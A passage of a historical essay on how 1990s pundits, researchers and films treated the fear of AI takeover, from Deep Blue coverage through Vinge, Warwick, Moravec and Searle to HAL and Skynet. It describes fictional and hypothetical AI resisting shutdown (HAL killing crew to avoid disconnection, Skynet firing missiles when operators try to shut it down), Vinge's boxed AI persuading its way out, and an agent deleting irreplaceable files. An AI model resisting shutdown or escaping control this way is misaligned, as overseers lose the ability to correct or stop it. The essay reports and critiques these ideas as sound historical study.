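Krauthammer's essay of 26 May 1997 was the most developed case for alarm. He dismissed the sixth game, which Kasparov had lost through a lapse of memory, and treated the second as the important one. Kasparov had steered it into a closed position, where the pieces have little contact with one another and there is little to calculate. Computers usually played aimlessly in such positions, but Deep Blue played so well that grandmasters said they would have taken it for a great human player.

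Krauthammer concluded from this that the machine had passed a limited Turing test. In the original test, proposed by Alan Turing in 1950, a judge questions a hidden person and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Krauthammer admitted that passing it "for chess only" was "a very big caveat". But if a machine could do it in one field, others might follow.

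He then repeated the argument from his Time column that quantity becomes quality. IBM's programmers had built a machine that only calculated, without trying to imitate human thought, and the result looked like intuition. He thought evolution had done much the same with brains, so unless human thought depends on a miracle, he saw no reason why silicon should not produce it too, along with consciousness and free will.

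Krauthammer said the scariest moment of the match came when Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, was asked about a particular move and answered that "you can never know for sure exactly why it did what it did". The machine also would not always repeat a move, because its 32 linked computers might exchange messages in a slightly different order the second time and arrive at a different choice. Krauthammer granted that this was not free will, but he saw it as a first departure from the predictable adding machine. He wrote, "It will grow ever beyond our control, even our understanding."

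Finally, he considered the sceptics' claim that a machine could never feel pain, guilt or joy. He suspected they were right, and thought this made matters worse, because people would then share the planet with creatures that surpassed them in logic but had none of the feelings that make human beings humane.

The argument is weakest where it links understanding to control. Campbell was describing a practical difficulty, that nobody can retrace billions of calculations by hand, but the second game could still be explained in general terms. Schaeffer and Plaat report that Deep Blue had first preferred a queen move that won material, then calculated that Kasparov would get too much in return, and spent about 15 minutes finding a better move. The draw it allowed him at the end was just further ahead than it could search. The same search produced both the brilliant move and the oversight. However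 baffling its choices were, Deep Blue could only display a move, which an IBM employee then played on the board.

The argument from the brain is stronger. So is the point about feelings, since a machine can be dangerous without hating anyone. But Krauthammer did not explain how a machine that picks chess moves would acquire purposes of its own. He thought general intelligence might take decades more progress in computing, and that self-awareness and autonomous will would take "perhaps a few centuries more".

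He also didn't call for any action, such as a law, a research programme, a committee or a warning label. He ended the essay by comparing Deep Blue to an ape that has just made its first arrow, and said that the rest of the script was predictable. If so, a frightened reader could do nothing. In Snow and Benford's terms, he offered a diagnosis without a remedy, and his deadline of around 2300 gave readers little reason to act at the time.

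Hoekenga thinks Krauthammer expressed a fear that less dramatic pundits also felt. She may be right, though unspoken fear is hard to demonstrate. The best sign of it is McDermott's comment to her ten years later that everybody had "rushed to reassuring pieces" explaining that computers could not think. Editors presumably believed their readers wanted reassurance.

### "Performed by people, not machines"

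Much of the reassurance made the same point as Krauthammer's son. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who had helped popularise virtual reality, gave the fullest version in *Why the Deep Blues?*, where he argued that a team of people had built a very fast machine and found a better way to represent the problem of choosing a chess move. Faster hardware alone would eventually have beaten the champion, but the team's cleverness had made it happen sooner, so Lanier considered the win a victory for human thought.

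Lanier's worry was nearly the opposite of Krauthammer's. He thought that people who believe a computer is intelligent make themselves stupider to suit it. For example, some borrowed money they did not need because credit-rating programs gave borrowers better ratings. If they saw the same program as a tool, they would complain and its designers would have to improve it. He applied the same idea to the match, arguing that Kasparov had frightened himself by imagining a sinister opponent with a stone face "where in fact there was absolutely nothing".

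In Britain, a writer for Prospect called the affair a triumph of superstition. People, the writer argued, had given human qualities to a machine that deserved them no more than a chainsaw does, and had then become frightened of their own invention. The writer saw humanity as the only side in the contest, and said that "we will" make the next move, rather than the machines.

Schaeffer and Plaat, who knew the technology best, accused the press of creating "the false image of a technological monster" and playing on its audience's fear of the unknown. They saw the result as a human triumph and thought beating a chess champion was minor compared with the real problems of AI.

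These replies were right about 1997. People had built Deep Blue, chosen its goal and tuned how it evaluated positions, and IBM could switch it off. But the replies addressed who deserved the credit, and building one machine does not guarantee that people can control every later one. Krauthammer had been writing about those later machines, and almost nobody argued with him about them, perhaps because a problem he placed centuries away did not seem to need an answer.

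A more hopeful writer did make a policy proposal, which was aimed at better AI. In The Christian Science Monitor's *What Deep Blue Taught Kasparov*, John Arquilla of the US Naval Postgraduate School foresaw a "harmonious" relationship between people and intelligent machines. He wanted more research money for conceptual projects and less reliance on raw speed, partly for the sake of military efficiency.

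### IBM's publicity, and the end of the story

IBM had good reason to encourage the drama. According to Saletan, it spent around $5 million to build and program the machine, hold the match and pay the prize money. More than 300 reporters came, and 4 million people visited the match's website. Marketing analysts valued the publicity at about $150 million. Schaeffer and Plaat report that IBM's own estimate was $500 million, up from $250 million for the first match. The gap between the estimates suggests that nobody really knew, but by any of them the publicity was worth many times what IBM spent. IBM's share price also reached a record high.

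IBM had the most to gain from selling the match as a battle between man and machine, but being known as the company whose machine had humiliated mankind would have been bad for business. It therefore also told reporters that there was nothing to fear. The philosopher Tim van Gelder (1997) observed in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, published in the Australian magazine Quadrant, that IBM did not want the public to see it as Dr Frankenstein, so it was quick to advertise Deep Blue's limitations. Its representatives said that the machine merely cranked out possibilities, and that ordinary people would benefit when similar computers managed traffic. The head of the Deep Blue team, C. J. Tan, said the victory showed "what technology can do for man".

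Some people were angry with IBM, but their complaint was about the fairness of the chess match. Lev Alburt, a former US champion, told the New York Times that the match had been a show and offered to bet $10,000 that the machine would lose to a grandmaster outside the top 50. Kasparov wrote in Time that IBM owed him "and all mankind" a rematch, which only IBM could grant. He wanted ten games over twenty days, an independent organiser, and records of games that Deep Blue had played against others.

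IBM refused a rematch and took the computer apart, according to a radio programme quoted in *A Day That Will Live In Infamy*, a thread on the US Chess Federation's forum. Without a rematch, reporters had no next event to cover. Nobody seems to have measured how fast the coverage fell, and van Gelder was still writing about the match at Christmas. But by 6 June the AI pioneer John McCarthy, in a book review for *Science* called *AI as Sport* (1997), was describing the match as the end of a 22-year engineering effort and "a major sporting event".

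Deep Blue was still famous three years after the match, when a marketing survey cited by Hoekenga rated it as a celebrity on a level with Batman and just above Count Chocula, a cartoon vampire and breakfast cereal mascot.

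## Who told the press that machines would take over, and how did other researchers answer?

While Krauthammer wrote of centuries, a few scientists and engineers were telling the public to expect machines cleverer than people within decades. The best known were Vernor Vinge, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil in the United States, Kevin Warwick in Britain and Hugo de Garis in Japan. They offered plenty of arguments and dates but little that a worried reader could do, and usually advised people to merge with the machines. Their critics mostly disputed whether a computer could have a mind, or complained about showmanship, and rarely asked whether people could keep control of something more intelligent than themselves.

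### Vernor Vinge and the singularity

Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, first wrote about the singularity in the magazine Omni in January 1983, according to his publication list, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He set the idea out fully at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) forecast that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He admitted that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

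Vinge reasoned from decades of steady improvement in computer hardware and from an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection, which depends on some creatures surviving and others dying. People can imagine the result of an action without performing it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected a superhuman intelligence to bring a similar jump in speed, and to use it partly to build a still better successor. I. J. Good had argued much the same in 1965, with the proviso that the first such machine be docile. Vinge thought the machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

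Unlike Krauthammer, he then asked what anyone could do about it, and he rejected the obvious answers one by one.

Vinge argued that laws against building such machines would fail because every advance in automation gives its owner an economic or military advantage, so a country that banned the work would only let someone else get there first. He thought that locking the machine up, as the engineer Eric Drexler had suggested, would fail too. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. The prisoner could do ten years of thinking in about five minutes of the masters' time, and could surely come up with helpful-sounding advice that led to his release. Vinge also argued that rules built into the machine's mind, like the laws Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots, would make it less able than an unrestricted machine if they were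 strict enough to be safe, and that competition would favour the unrestricted one.

Vinge made his case against bans too quickly. Most governments had by then signed a treaty banning biological weapons, even though a country can also gain by cheating on such a ban. The Soviet Union had cheated on a large scale, which supports Vinge, but the treaty still gave other governments a standard to hold it to. He did not consider whether a similar treaty might at least slow the development of dangerous machines.

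He put what hope he had in "intelligence amplification", meaning computers that make people cleverer instead of replacing them. His examples include chess tournaments for teams of one human and one computer, better software for group work, and direct connections between nerves and silicon. He had hoped this route would prove clearly safer, but conceded that he could not show it was. A few amplified people might become a sinister elite, and humans have aggression evolved over millions of years, which a machine built from scratch might lack. He did not want less money for AI, and was sure only that intelligence amplification projects might give people more options.

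Few newspaper readers are likely to have come across any of this in 1993. A slightly changed version of Vinge's paper appeared that winter in Whole Earth Review, a small magazine with countercultural roots. The Extropians, a group who wanted to use technology to go beyond human biological limits, discussed the idea most keenly. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the singularity on the group's email list for two weeks in September 1998, and Vinge joined in. One question was whether people could understand posthuman minds at all, which was far removed from deciding what to ask of Congress.

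### Kevin Warwick, Britain's robot prophet

Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, had a much larger audience. Salon's *Professor cyborg* described him as the futurist British newspapers were most likely to quote predicting that computers might conquer the world within a lifetime.

Warwick was already making the prediction in 1995. *Machines 'could take over planet'* (Connor, 1995), published in the Independent on 11 September, reported that Warwick had told a British Association meeting to expect a computer with some human thinking abilities within fifty years. He said that a more intelligent form of life could begin taking over the planet by the end of the twenty-first century. He was fairly cautious at this point, saying that this was possible and that it would be crazy to rule it out. He asked how people treat animals less intelligent than themselves, and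 said that nobody could count on robots to be kinder. He also said that people would be left behind unless they found a way of "clipping extra power on to our brains".

In her January feature *The rise of robo sapiens*, Nelson (1997) told readers that most scientists predicted a helpful coexistence between robots and people. The researchers she interviewed were working on a machine that prepares the thigh bone for a new hip, a mechanical tuna that finds underwater pollution, and a red-eyed robot security guard called Victoria. None of them gives a reason why a much more intelligent machine would go on being helpful. Warwick did address this, saying that such a machine would simply decide that it did not want to be ordered around. He thought people might end up as its pets.

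Warwick's book *March of the Machines* came out on 6 March 1997, two months before Deep Blue defeated Kasparov. *Come in humans, your time is up* (Warwick, 1997), published in the Times Higher Education Supplement on 7 March, is the shortest version of his case that machines would take over.

Warwick argued that people dominate the earth because they are its most intelligent animals, since plenty of others are stronger or faster, so only a more intelligent rival could displace them. He thought no such rival would come from biology. If a child were born with a thousand times the normal brainpower, he joked, people could drop it in the Thames with its feet in concrete. But machines were getting more intelligent all the time. They might never think like people or be conscious, but he thought this made no difference.

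He then had to explain how an intelligent machine could do harm. He thought a network that couldn't act physically could take over the banks and the stock exchange, but not much more. It would become dangerous when armies connected such networks to missiles and pilotless aircraft that respond to an attack automatically. An intelligent system might decide to fire first, especially if the enemy had one too, and the war would become a chess game between machines, with humans as the pawns.

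He gave two replies to the objection that people can always switch a machine off. He said that switching off your own side's machines in a war leaves you defenceless, and that in peacetime people come to depend on a system so heavily that nobody can turn it off. He gave the internet as an example of such a system.

This part of the argument was good because it needs no malicious robot. An army that relies on automated defences cannot easily give them up on its own. But the step from there to a takeover is weaker, because a system can be impossible to switch off without having any aims, as the road network is. Warwick wrote that people were giving the internet more and more intelligence and would therefore lose control of it altogether, but he did not say where its aims would come from.

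Good had dealt with the off switch more cleverly in 1970. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes a passage in which he imagined a machine that recommends who should operate it. The machine picks older men who do not fear for their jobs, makes sure they are well paid, and later replaces them with robots. Good concluded that people should watch the machine's motivation, as they do with politicians.

The joke about the Thames also undermines the claim that intelligence is enough to take over. The superhuman child loses because other people already hold the power. By the same reasoning, machines would become dangerous only if people first put them in charge of weapons, banks and communications, which people could refuse to do. Warwick could have demanded on these grounds, for example, that the Ministry of Defence ban weapons that fire without a human order. Instead, he told readers in his article to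 prepare for slavery, perhaps on human farms, and to enjoy being top dog while it lasted.

### The implant as a remedy

In October 1999 Warwick told Salon that computers would match or exceed the power of human brains in twenty to thirty years, or between 2019 and 2029. Four years earlier he had allowed until 2045 for a machine with only some human abilities. His remedy was to connect machine intelligence to the human brain before machines pulled too far ahead, and he called this "a race against time".

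In August 1998 he had a doctor put a small glass capsule containing electronics under the skin of his own arm. When sensors in the doorways of his building detected it, doors opened, lights came on and his computer greeted him by name. He had it removed after nine days, partly because he feared the glass might break. The next implant was to go around the nerve fibres in his arm and exchange signals with a computer. His wife had agreed to have one too, so that they could try sending signals between their nervous systems, and the tabloids called it the "love chip".

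Neither capsule made Warwick more intelligent. The first let a computer track his location, and the second was meant to record movements and perhaps emotions. Even if a later device did increase intelligence, it would be an odd defence against takeover, because only the machine half of the partnership could keep improving. People can petition a government to keep computers away from missiles, but Warwick's proposal left them nothing to do except wait for an operation that did not yet exist.

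In the same interview he called it "crazy and stupid" to let machines have any say in running the world, which came close to proposing a policy. Salon remarked that he then went straight on to describe his own experiments in making machines more intelligent.

Warwick's "seven dwarfs" were small wheeled robots that learned by trial and error to avoid obstacles and follow one another. One of them learned to move around a pen in Reading and then trained a robot in Buffalo, New York, over the internet. Warwick called this a fairly simple demonstration that robots do not merely follow a program. The experiment got into the Guinness Book of World Records.

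Journalists enjoyed him and made fun of him, often in the same article. The Guardian called the implant "a stunt in cybernetics", and the Glasgow Herald described him as performing party tricks to attract funding. Times Higher Education mentions an electronic cat, Hissing Sid, that British Airways staff refused to let on a flight, and an experiment in which watching the television show *This Morning* raised people's IQ scores more than last-minute revision did. The same profile credits him with more than 300 research papers and a professorship at 32, so he was an established academic. But newspapers could run his warning as entertainment, and readers who were amused by him had little reason to worry about the robots.

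### What Britain's AI society said

In December 2000 Warwick gave the Royal Institution Christmas Lectures, the science lectures for young people that Michael Faraday had started in 1825. Some scientists called him a buffoon. Britain's oldest and largest AI society was called the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and the Simulation of Behaviour, and its committee decided to object in public.

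Colton (2000) wrote the committee's statement in *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*. He called Warwick a "computologer", someone who does with computer science what an astrologer does with astronomy. The committee worried about the effect on children, although Colton allowed that Warwick probably would not tell them they would be slaves of robots by their fifties. He wrote that a badge on Warwick's shirt would have worked as well as the implant, and that calling it an experiment trivialised serious devices such as pacemakers. He also argued that Warwick should not act as a spokesman for AI researchers, because his views were far from those of most of them.

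The complaint about the implant was fair, but the committee said almost nothing about a machine takeover. Colton did not dispute that intelligence gives power, or that armies might come to depend on automatic weapons. He wrote that AI researchers refrained from predicting the long-term future and got on with proving theorems, finding protein structures and beating chess grandmasters.

Avoiding forecasts was an understandable habit after the failed promises that had led to the AI winter. But someone who makes no forecasts has no grounds for ruling out a danger, and can say only that nobody knows. Because the committee would not discuss the distant future, reporters who wanted a professor's opinion on it had to go to people like Warwick.

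The claim about the majority is also weaker than it sounds, because Colton cited no survey. Andrew (1999) had reviewed a revised edition of Warwick's book in *In the Mind of the Machine*, written for the journal Kybernetes. He guessed, also without citing a survey, that most people in AI and computing would be generally sympathetic to the book's approach.

Andrew's review is the best reply to Warwick from the period, because he took the control argument seriously. He pointed out that Warwick mostly uses "intelligence" to mean the power to dominate. That definition makes it trivially true that the most intelligent creatures dominate, but it can't settle the more interesting question of whether being good at chess or banking makes a machine any better at dominating.

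Andrew objected mainly to Warwick's comparison of a machine that can grow without limit with a human brain that cannot. He thought the real contest would be between a breakaway group of machines and humans who still had other machines on their side, which made a takeover look rather less likely. His argument assumes that the machines on the human side would stay loyal and be about as capable as the others. Neither is certain, but Andrew did give a reason to expect people to keep control, which the AI society did not.

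Andrew also took the subject seriously. He agreed that the threat would come from systems with self-preservation among their goals, and that stock-market networks or cruise missiles might acquire such a goal. He thought people could bring disaster on themselves without a machine takeover, by using machines in wars, ignoring harmful side effects, or relying on systems that seem dependable but hide a bug. He called the book timely, but his four-page review appeared in a cybernetics journal and could not reach as many people as the Christmas Lectures.

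### Hugo de Garis and the coming war

Hugo de Garis led the Brain Builder Group at ATR, a research laboratory in Kyoto. He called future superhuman machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects, and had written about them since 1989. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), he predicted that within one to two human generations computers would contain millions or billions of artificial neurons. He expected scientists to use these computers to discover how the brain works and build what they learned into better ones, until the machines became the main issue in world politics.

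De Garis was meanwhile trying to build an artificial brain. In the abstract for a 1997 seminar, *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, he reported neural circuits with 10 million neurons so far and promised a billion by 2001. A billion is about a hundredth of the number in a human brain. In an article from about the end of 1999, he was still planning the second-generation machine that could handle that many. He wrote that the next century's dominant political question would be whether humanity should build "godlike brains that one day may decide to exterminate us".

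World Wide Words, a website about new vocabulary, gives 2050 as Hugo de Garis's date for superhuman computers and quotes the Independent using his word "artilect" in November 1999. His project at the time was Robokitten, which was meant to be as intelligent as a kitten. The site joked that it was hardly a threat to human dominance.

Knowledge (XXG)'s *Hugo de Garis*, a copy of his Wikipedia entry, explains that de Garis predicted a "gigadeath" war between supporters of artilects, whom he called Cosmists, and their opponents, whom he called Terrans, with billions killed. He was therefore the only one of the five speakers to forecast something like an AI-risk movement. But the Terrans were hypothetical, and he did not try to recruit any. He kept building artificial brains, although he regarded them as potentially more destructive than nuclear weapons.

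Television producers liked this contradiction. *Hugo de Garis*, a mailing-list post from June 2000, describes a Discovery Channel film in which de Garis says people ask whether he is some sort of Frankenstein, and adds, "Yes, I think I am." The programme makers filmed him for three weeks in Britain, Belgium and Spain to get ten minutes on screen, and the film also showed the Bomb and human skulls.

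The AI researcher Chris Malcolm answered that de Garis was telling entertaining horror stories that had happened to catch the media's attention. This seems an accurate description of the Discovery Channel film, but it does not address de Garis's question of who gets to decide whether such machines should exist.

### Moravec and Kurzweil: join the machines

The other two, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, were more cheerful about machines overtaking people. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, credit Moravec with the school's main ideas and Kurzweil with popularising them. Both men held that computer hardware would improve exponentially, that machines would equal people and soon afterwards far surpass them, and that people could keep up only by moving their minds into machines.

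Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, set this out in *Mind Children* in 1988. By 1992 he estimated that computers would have the raw power of a human brain in ten to forty years. Vinge reports that most participants in a workshop that year at Thinking Machines, a supercomputer maker, agreed with him. A minority thought that single neurons might do much more computing than people generally believed. In that case the brain was up to ten billion times as powerful as the computers of 1992, and human-level machines might never come.

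In a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, Moravec wrote that intelligent machines threaten human existence, because even a machine only as clever as a person would have enormous advantages in any competition. He still thought people had "very little choice" but to rush to build them, because sooner or later a deadly virus, an asteroid or some other disaster would arrive. A larger and more competent culture could deal with more of these disasters, and the biggest ones happen least often, so a culture that grew fast enough would have some chance of surviving forever.

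The mathematics is sound. A civilisation that faces a 10% chance of destruction every century has about a 0.5% chance of lasting fifty centuries, and it will eventually be destroyed. If growth instead halves the danger each century, from 10% to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the civilisation has about an 81% chance of never being destroyed.

But the sum shows only that growth helps if it is safe, and Moravec had just said that the machines were a threat. His other disasters don't explain the hurry either, because the sun will not expand dangerously for an extremely long time and large asteroids rarely hit the earth. He was also counting the survival of a culture, which he thought could continue in machines after ordinary human beings were gone. Anyone who minds that outcome will find his case for rushing much less convincing.

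Kurzweil, an inventor whose company had sold dictation software, published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in January 1999. Tech Monitor reported that he calculated computers would exceed the human brain's computing power around 2020, and that the New York Times Book Review judged his book the best of several new ones, including Moravec's *Robot*. Kurzweil saw no takeover to prevent. In *On Ray Kurzweil's The Age Of Spiritual Machines*, Sawyer and Dewdney (1999) wrote in the Ottawa Citizen that he expected people to accept computer implants willingly and to have the technology to upload copies of their minds within a few decades.

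Geraci and Robinson see the structure of a Jewish or Christian apocalypse in the work of Moravec and Kurzweil. The body is slow to learn and bound to die, a new world replaces the old one, and the faithful enter it in better bodies. The comparison helps explain why neither man's readers became protesters, since people who hope an event will save them want it to come sooner. The software engineer Bill Joy, a reader who disliked that future, turned the same forecasts into a public warning in 2000.

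### Searle, Penrose and the question of consciousness

John Searle reviewed Kurzweil in The New York Review of Books on 8 April 1999, in an essay called "I Married a Computer". He assumed for the sake of argument that computers could and would do everything Kurzweil said they would, but objected that none of this would make them conscious.

Searle adapted a famous argument of his to Deep Blue. He imagined a man who does not know chess, locked in a room and given symbols that are meaningless to him but stand for positions on a board. The man looks up each set of symbols in a rule book and passes back the symbols it prescribes. With a good enough rule book he wins games, but he understands nothing about chess. Searle argued that a computer running the program does the same thing as the man, so it understands nothing either. In his view, simulating a brain does not produce a mind, just as a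 perfect computer simulation of a stomach does not digest a pizza.

This is a strong objection to Kurzweil's promise of immortality. If the copy of you in the computer is not conscious, you would not survive being uploaded. But the objection does not answer the fear of a takeover, because the man in the room still wins. Warwick had said that his machines might never be conscious, and Krauthammer thought that machines without feelings would be more dangerous.

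Searle compared Deep Blue to a steel robot that carries a football and that nobody can tackle. He wrote that such a robot would tell us nothing about how people play football and was therefore irrelevant to human concerns. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the robot could still hurt anyone in its way.

Kurzweil and Moravec both replied to Searle, but the exchange was about whether a machine could understand or feel, and nobody asked what such a machine might do. In the letters that The New York Review of Books printed on 20 May, Kurzweil argued that the man is only one part of the system, and that the understanding lies in the whole pattern of the program and its notes, just as no single neuron holds his own understanding of English. He said he was proposing a working equivalent of the brain, not a mere simulation. Searle answered that a pocket calculator is a working equivalent of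 a person doing sums, but has no thoughts about them. Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, estimated that the man would need perhaps 50,000 years of rote work for each second of intelligent conversation, and held that a machine able to attribute feelings to itself would really have them.

Other reviewers criticised Kurzweil's philosophy. Colin McGinn, who reviewed his and Moravec's books together for the New York Times, was sceptical about what they wrote on consciousness. The Nature Institute's *Where Shall the Mind Look for Itself?* quotes Diane Proudfoot's judgement in Science that Kurzweil's blunders in history and philosophy inspired little confidence in his ideas about the future. Such blunders are a reason to distrust his forecasts, but not evidence that machines would stay under control.

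Roger Penrose, the Oxford mathematician and physicist, made the more far-reaching objection that no computer program could capture human understanding. His argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) relied on a theorem of Kurt Gödel's, which shows that if a set of rules for proving things is consistent and powerful enough to include arithmetic, there is a true statement the rules cannot prove. Penrose argued that a human mathematician can nevertheless see that the statement is true, so the mathematician's understanding cannot consist in following those rules, or any other such set. He suspected that the brain relies on physics that nobody has yet discovered.

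The usual reply is that a mathematician can see this only by knowing that the rules are consistent, and nobody can be sure that the rules his own brain follows are consistent. But if Penrose was right, his argument would count against at least part of the fear. A machine without mathematical insight might never design a machine better than itself, in which case the runaway improvement Vinge described would not start. Vinge granted that there might never be a singularity if Penrose or Searle were right. He didn't need to concede this in Searle's case, because Searle denied that computers could be conscious but did not deny that they could be capable.

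Even if Penrose was right that computers lack understanding, the machines in Warwick's article, which ran stock exchanges and fired missiles, could still be dangerous. Deep Blue had beaten the best human chess player without anything Penrose would have called understanding.

Colton and his committee also rejected Penrose, as the computologer at the opposite extreme. They accused him of using ill-defined words such as "creativity" and "understanding" to claim that computers would never be intelligent. Newspaper readers could thus learn that Britain's AI researchers disagreed with predictions of both "never" and "soon", but the committee offered no timeline of its own.

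### Worries inside the field

A few AI researchers did write about machines doing harm. Marvin Minsky, who headed the AI laboratory at MIT, mixed boasting with something like a warning in 1967 when he said, "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets," according to American Heritage (2001). By 1982 he was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on. *AI Risk & Opportunity* lists his 1984 afterword to Vinge's novella *True Names* among works about machines that follow their instructions to bad ends. The classic story of this kind is Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), in which robots ordered to guard men from harm interfere in every part of human life and lobotomise those who resist.

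Ten years later, Weld and Etzioni (1994), two computer scientists at the University of Washington, turned this old worry into a research problem in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*. They were working on "softbots", programs that carry out tasks on a computer by planning a series of actions. They gave two examples of machines that cause harm while doing exactly what somebody told them to do. A softbot ordered to bring disk use below 90% succeeds by deleting files that its owner cannot replace. A robot mends a pothole but leaves its steamroller in the middle of a busy highway.

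Their remedy was a pair of rules that a planning program could check. The first, called *dont-disturb*, forbids the agent to make some condition false at any point in its plan. They defined it in logic:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ, for every step j

C is the condition; θ specifies the particular thing it applies to, such as one file; W₀ is the world before the agent starts; and Wⱼ is the world after its j-th action. The symbol ⊨ means that the condition holds in that world. So whatever was in order at the start must stay in order throughout. Because the agent does not have to repair what was already wrong, doing nothing satisfies every such rule, so any number of them can apply at once without contradicting one another.

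Suppose the condition is that every file either exists on the disk or has a copy on tape. The softbot considers deleting a paper that has no copy. Before adding that step to its plan, it works out that the deletion would violate the condition unless the paper is on tape. It can then copy the paper to tape first, or drop the deletion and look for other ways to free space. If there are none, it must refuse the order.

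The second rule, *restore*, requires the agent to tidy up when it has finished, for example by recompressing any files it had to open. A direct order overrides this rule but not *dont-disturb*.

The scheme worked only if the agent knew everything relevant about its world, nothing else could change that world while the agent acted, and every action had a predictable result. Someone also had to list in advance the things that mattered. Weld and Etzioni wanted to show what kind of technical problem safety was, and did not claim to have found the right method. They urged their colleagues to solve that problem before releasing such agents.

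This is close to Wiener's 1960 warning about giving a machine the wrong purpose, though it is not fully a fear of takeover, since a softbot pursues only the goals its owner gives it. It is also the only 1990s proposal discussed here that someone could have started work on immediately.

Weld and Etzioni believed that society would reject autonomous agents unless researchers found a credible way to make them safe, so the market would reward caution. Vinge believed that competition would instead reward whoever left the safety rules out. If companies would fix the problem out of self-interest, as Weld and Etzioni's argument implied, nobody needed a movement. Vinge's argument implied that a movement had a great deal to do, but he had also argued that it could not succeed.

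The table sets out the main positions. Where a speaker changed his date, it gives both.

| Speaker | Date predicted | Attitude | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Uneasy; thought nobody could prevent it | Use computers to make people cleverer, with no promise of safety |
| Moravec | Hardware equal to a brain between about 2002 and 2032 | Welcomed it, while admitting the threat | Press ahead, and move human minds into machines |
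| Warwick | Some human abilities by 2045 (said in 1995); human-level machines between 2019 and 2029 (said in 1999) | Alarmed but fatalistic | Brain implants |
| de Garis | Superhuman computers by 2050 | Afraid of the machines he was trying to build | Left it to a future political choice, and expected a war |
| Kurzweil | Computers ahead of the brain in computing power by about 2020 | Enthusiastic | Merge with the machines |
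| Colton and the AI society | Declined to predict | Annoyed by the publicity | Correct the public's picture of AI |
| Andrew | None | Sympathetic, but doubted an imminent takeover | None; expected people to have loyal machines on their side |
| Searle | None; accepted Kurzweil's for the sake of argument | Dismissed the idea of conscious computers | None |
| Penrose | Never | Thought computation could not produce understanding | None |
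| Minsky | Within ten years (said in 1967); withdrew his optimism by 1982 | Half joking | None in those remarks |
| Weld and Etzioni | None | Practical concern about harm from obedient agents | Build in safety rules before release |

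## What did films add to the fear?

Films gave the fear of an AI takeover its images, its names and most of its jokes, and they reached far more people than any professor did. It is much less certain whether they made anyone more afraid of real machines. The few experiments on this were done long after the 1990s and found little overall effect. Journalists in the 1990s often used HAL, the most famous film computer, to show how far real computers lagged behind.

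### Four ways to lose control

*2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which Stanley Kubrick directed and wrote with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, follows a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. HAL 9000, the computer that runs the ship, reports a fault in the equipment that keeps the ship in contact with Earth. The two astronauts who are awake can find nothing wrong, so they suspect HAL and plan to disconnect it. HAL learns of the plan by reading their lips through a window. It kills one of them during a spacewalk, cuts off the life support of three hibernating colleagues and refuses to let the last man, Dave Bowman, back into the ship. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and shuts down HAL's higher functions one by one.

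The usual explanation for why HAL kills the crew is that its instructions conflict. The Los Angeles Times' *2001 Is Near, but 'Hal' Is Not* (1997) blamed HAL's programming, which required it to lie to the crew about the true purpose of the mission. Garfinkel (1997), in the technology magazine Wired's cover story *Happy Birthday, HAL*, and Arthur (1996), in the Independent's *How close are we to creating HAL on Earth?*, gave a simpler reason, which is that the ship cannot complete its mission with HAL switched off. In this version HAL doesn't have to be mad or malicious, since a machine with almost any task has a reason to stop people from turning it off. HAL also gets its aims from its employers, whereas Kevin Warwick never explained where a dangerous machine would get its aims.

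In *WarGames* (1983), the US Air Force discovers in a drill that many of its officers will not turn the keys that launch nuclear missiles, so it gives the job to a computer. A teenager looking for new video games dials into the machine by accident and starts one called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer cannot tell the game from a real war, and it tries to win by searching for the real launch codes. The boy and the computer's inventor get it to play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner, and it calls off the war.

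*Terminator 2* (1991) has the best-known takeover. In the future the heroes are trying to prevent, the Pentagon hands its strategic defences to a network called Skynet. Skynet learns very fast and becomes self-aware on 29 August 1997. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, it fires missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home. Sarah Connor, her son and a reprogrammed killer robot break into the company developing the technology and, with help from the engineer in charge, destroy the research.

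By the time *The Matrix* (1999) begins, machines have defeated humanity. They grow people in pods and use them, in Salon's phrase, as "living batteries", while a computer simulation of ordinary late-1990s life keeps the captives' minds occupied. (This wouldn't work in reality, because a human body gives back less energy than it takes in as food.) A hacker called Neo, whom human rebels believe to be a prophesied saviour, learns to break the rules of the simulation.

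Individuals save the day in all these films, and institutions tend to cause the trouble. Mission planners make HAL lie, generals give a computer control of the missiles, and in *Terminator 2* Congress passes a Skynet funding bill. Congress could have rejected the bill, but a vote would have drawn a smaller audience than a gun battle. Of the four films, *Terminator 2* comes closest to proposing a policy, which is to stop the research before anyone builds the machine. But the heroes do this by blowing up a laboratory, so the film gave law-abiding viewers who agreed with them no example to follow.

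The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report written with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, gives two reasons why such plots keep coming back. Stories need conflict, and a world where nothing goes wrong is dull to watch. Studios also choose new films based on what sold before. Lana Wachowski, co-director of *The Matrix*, has complained about this habit.

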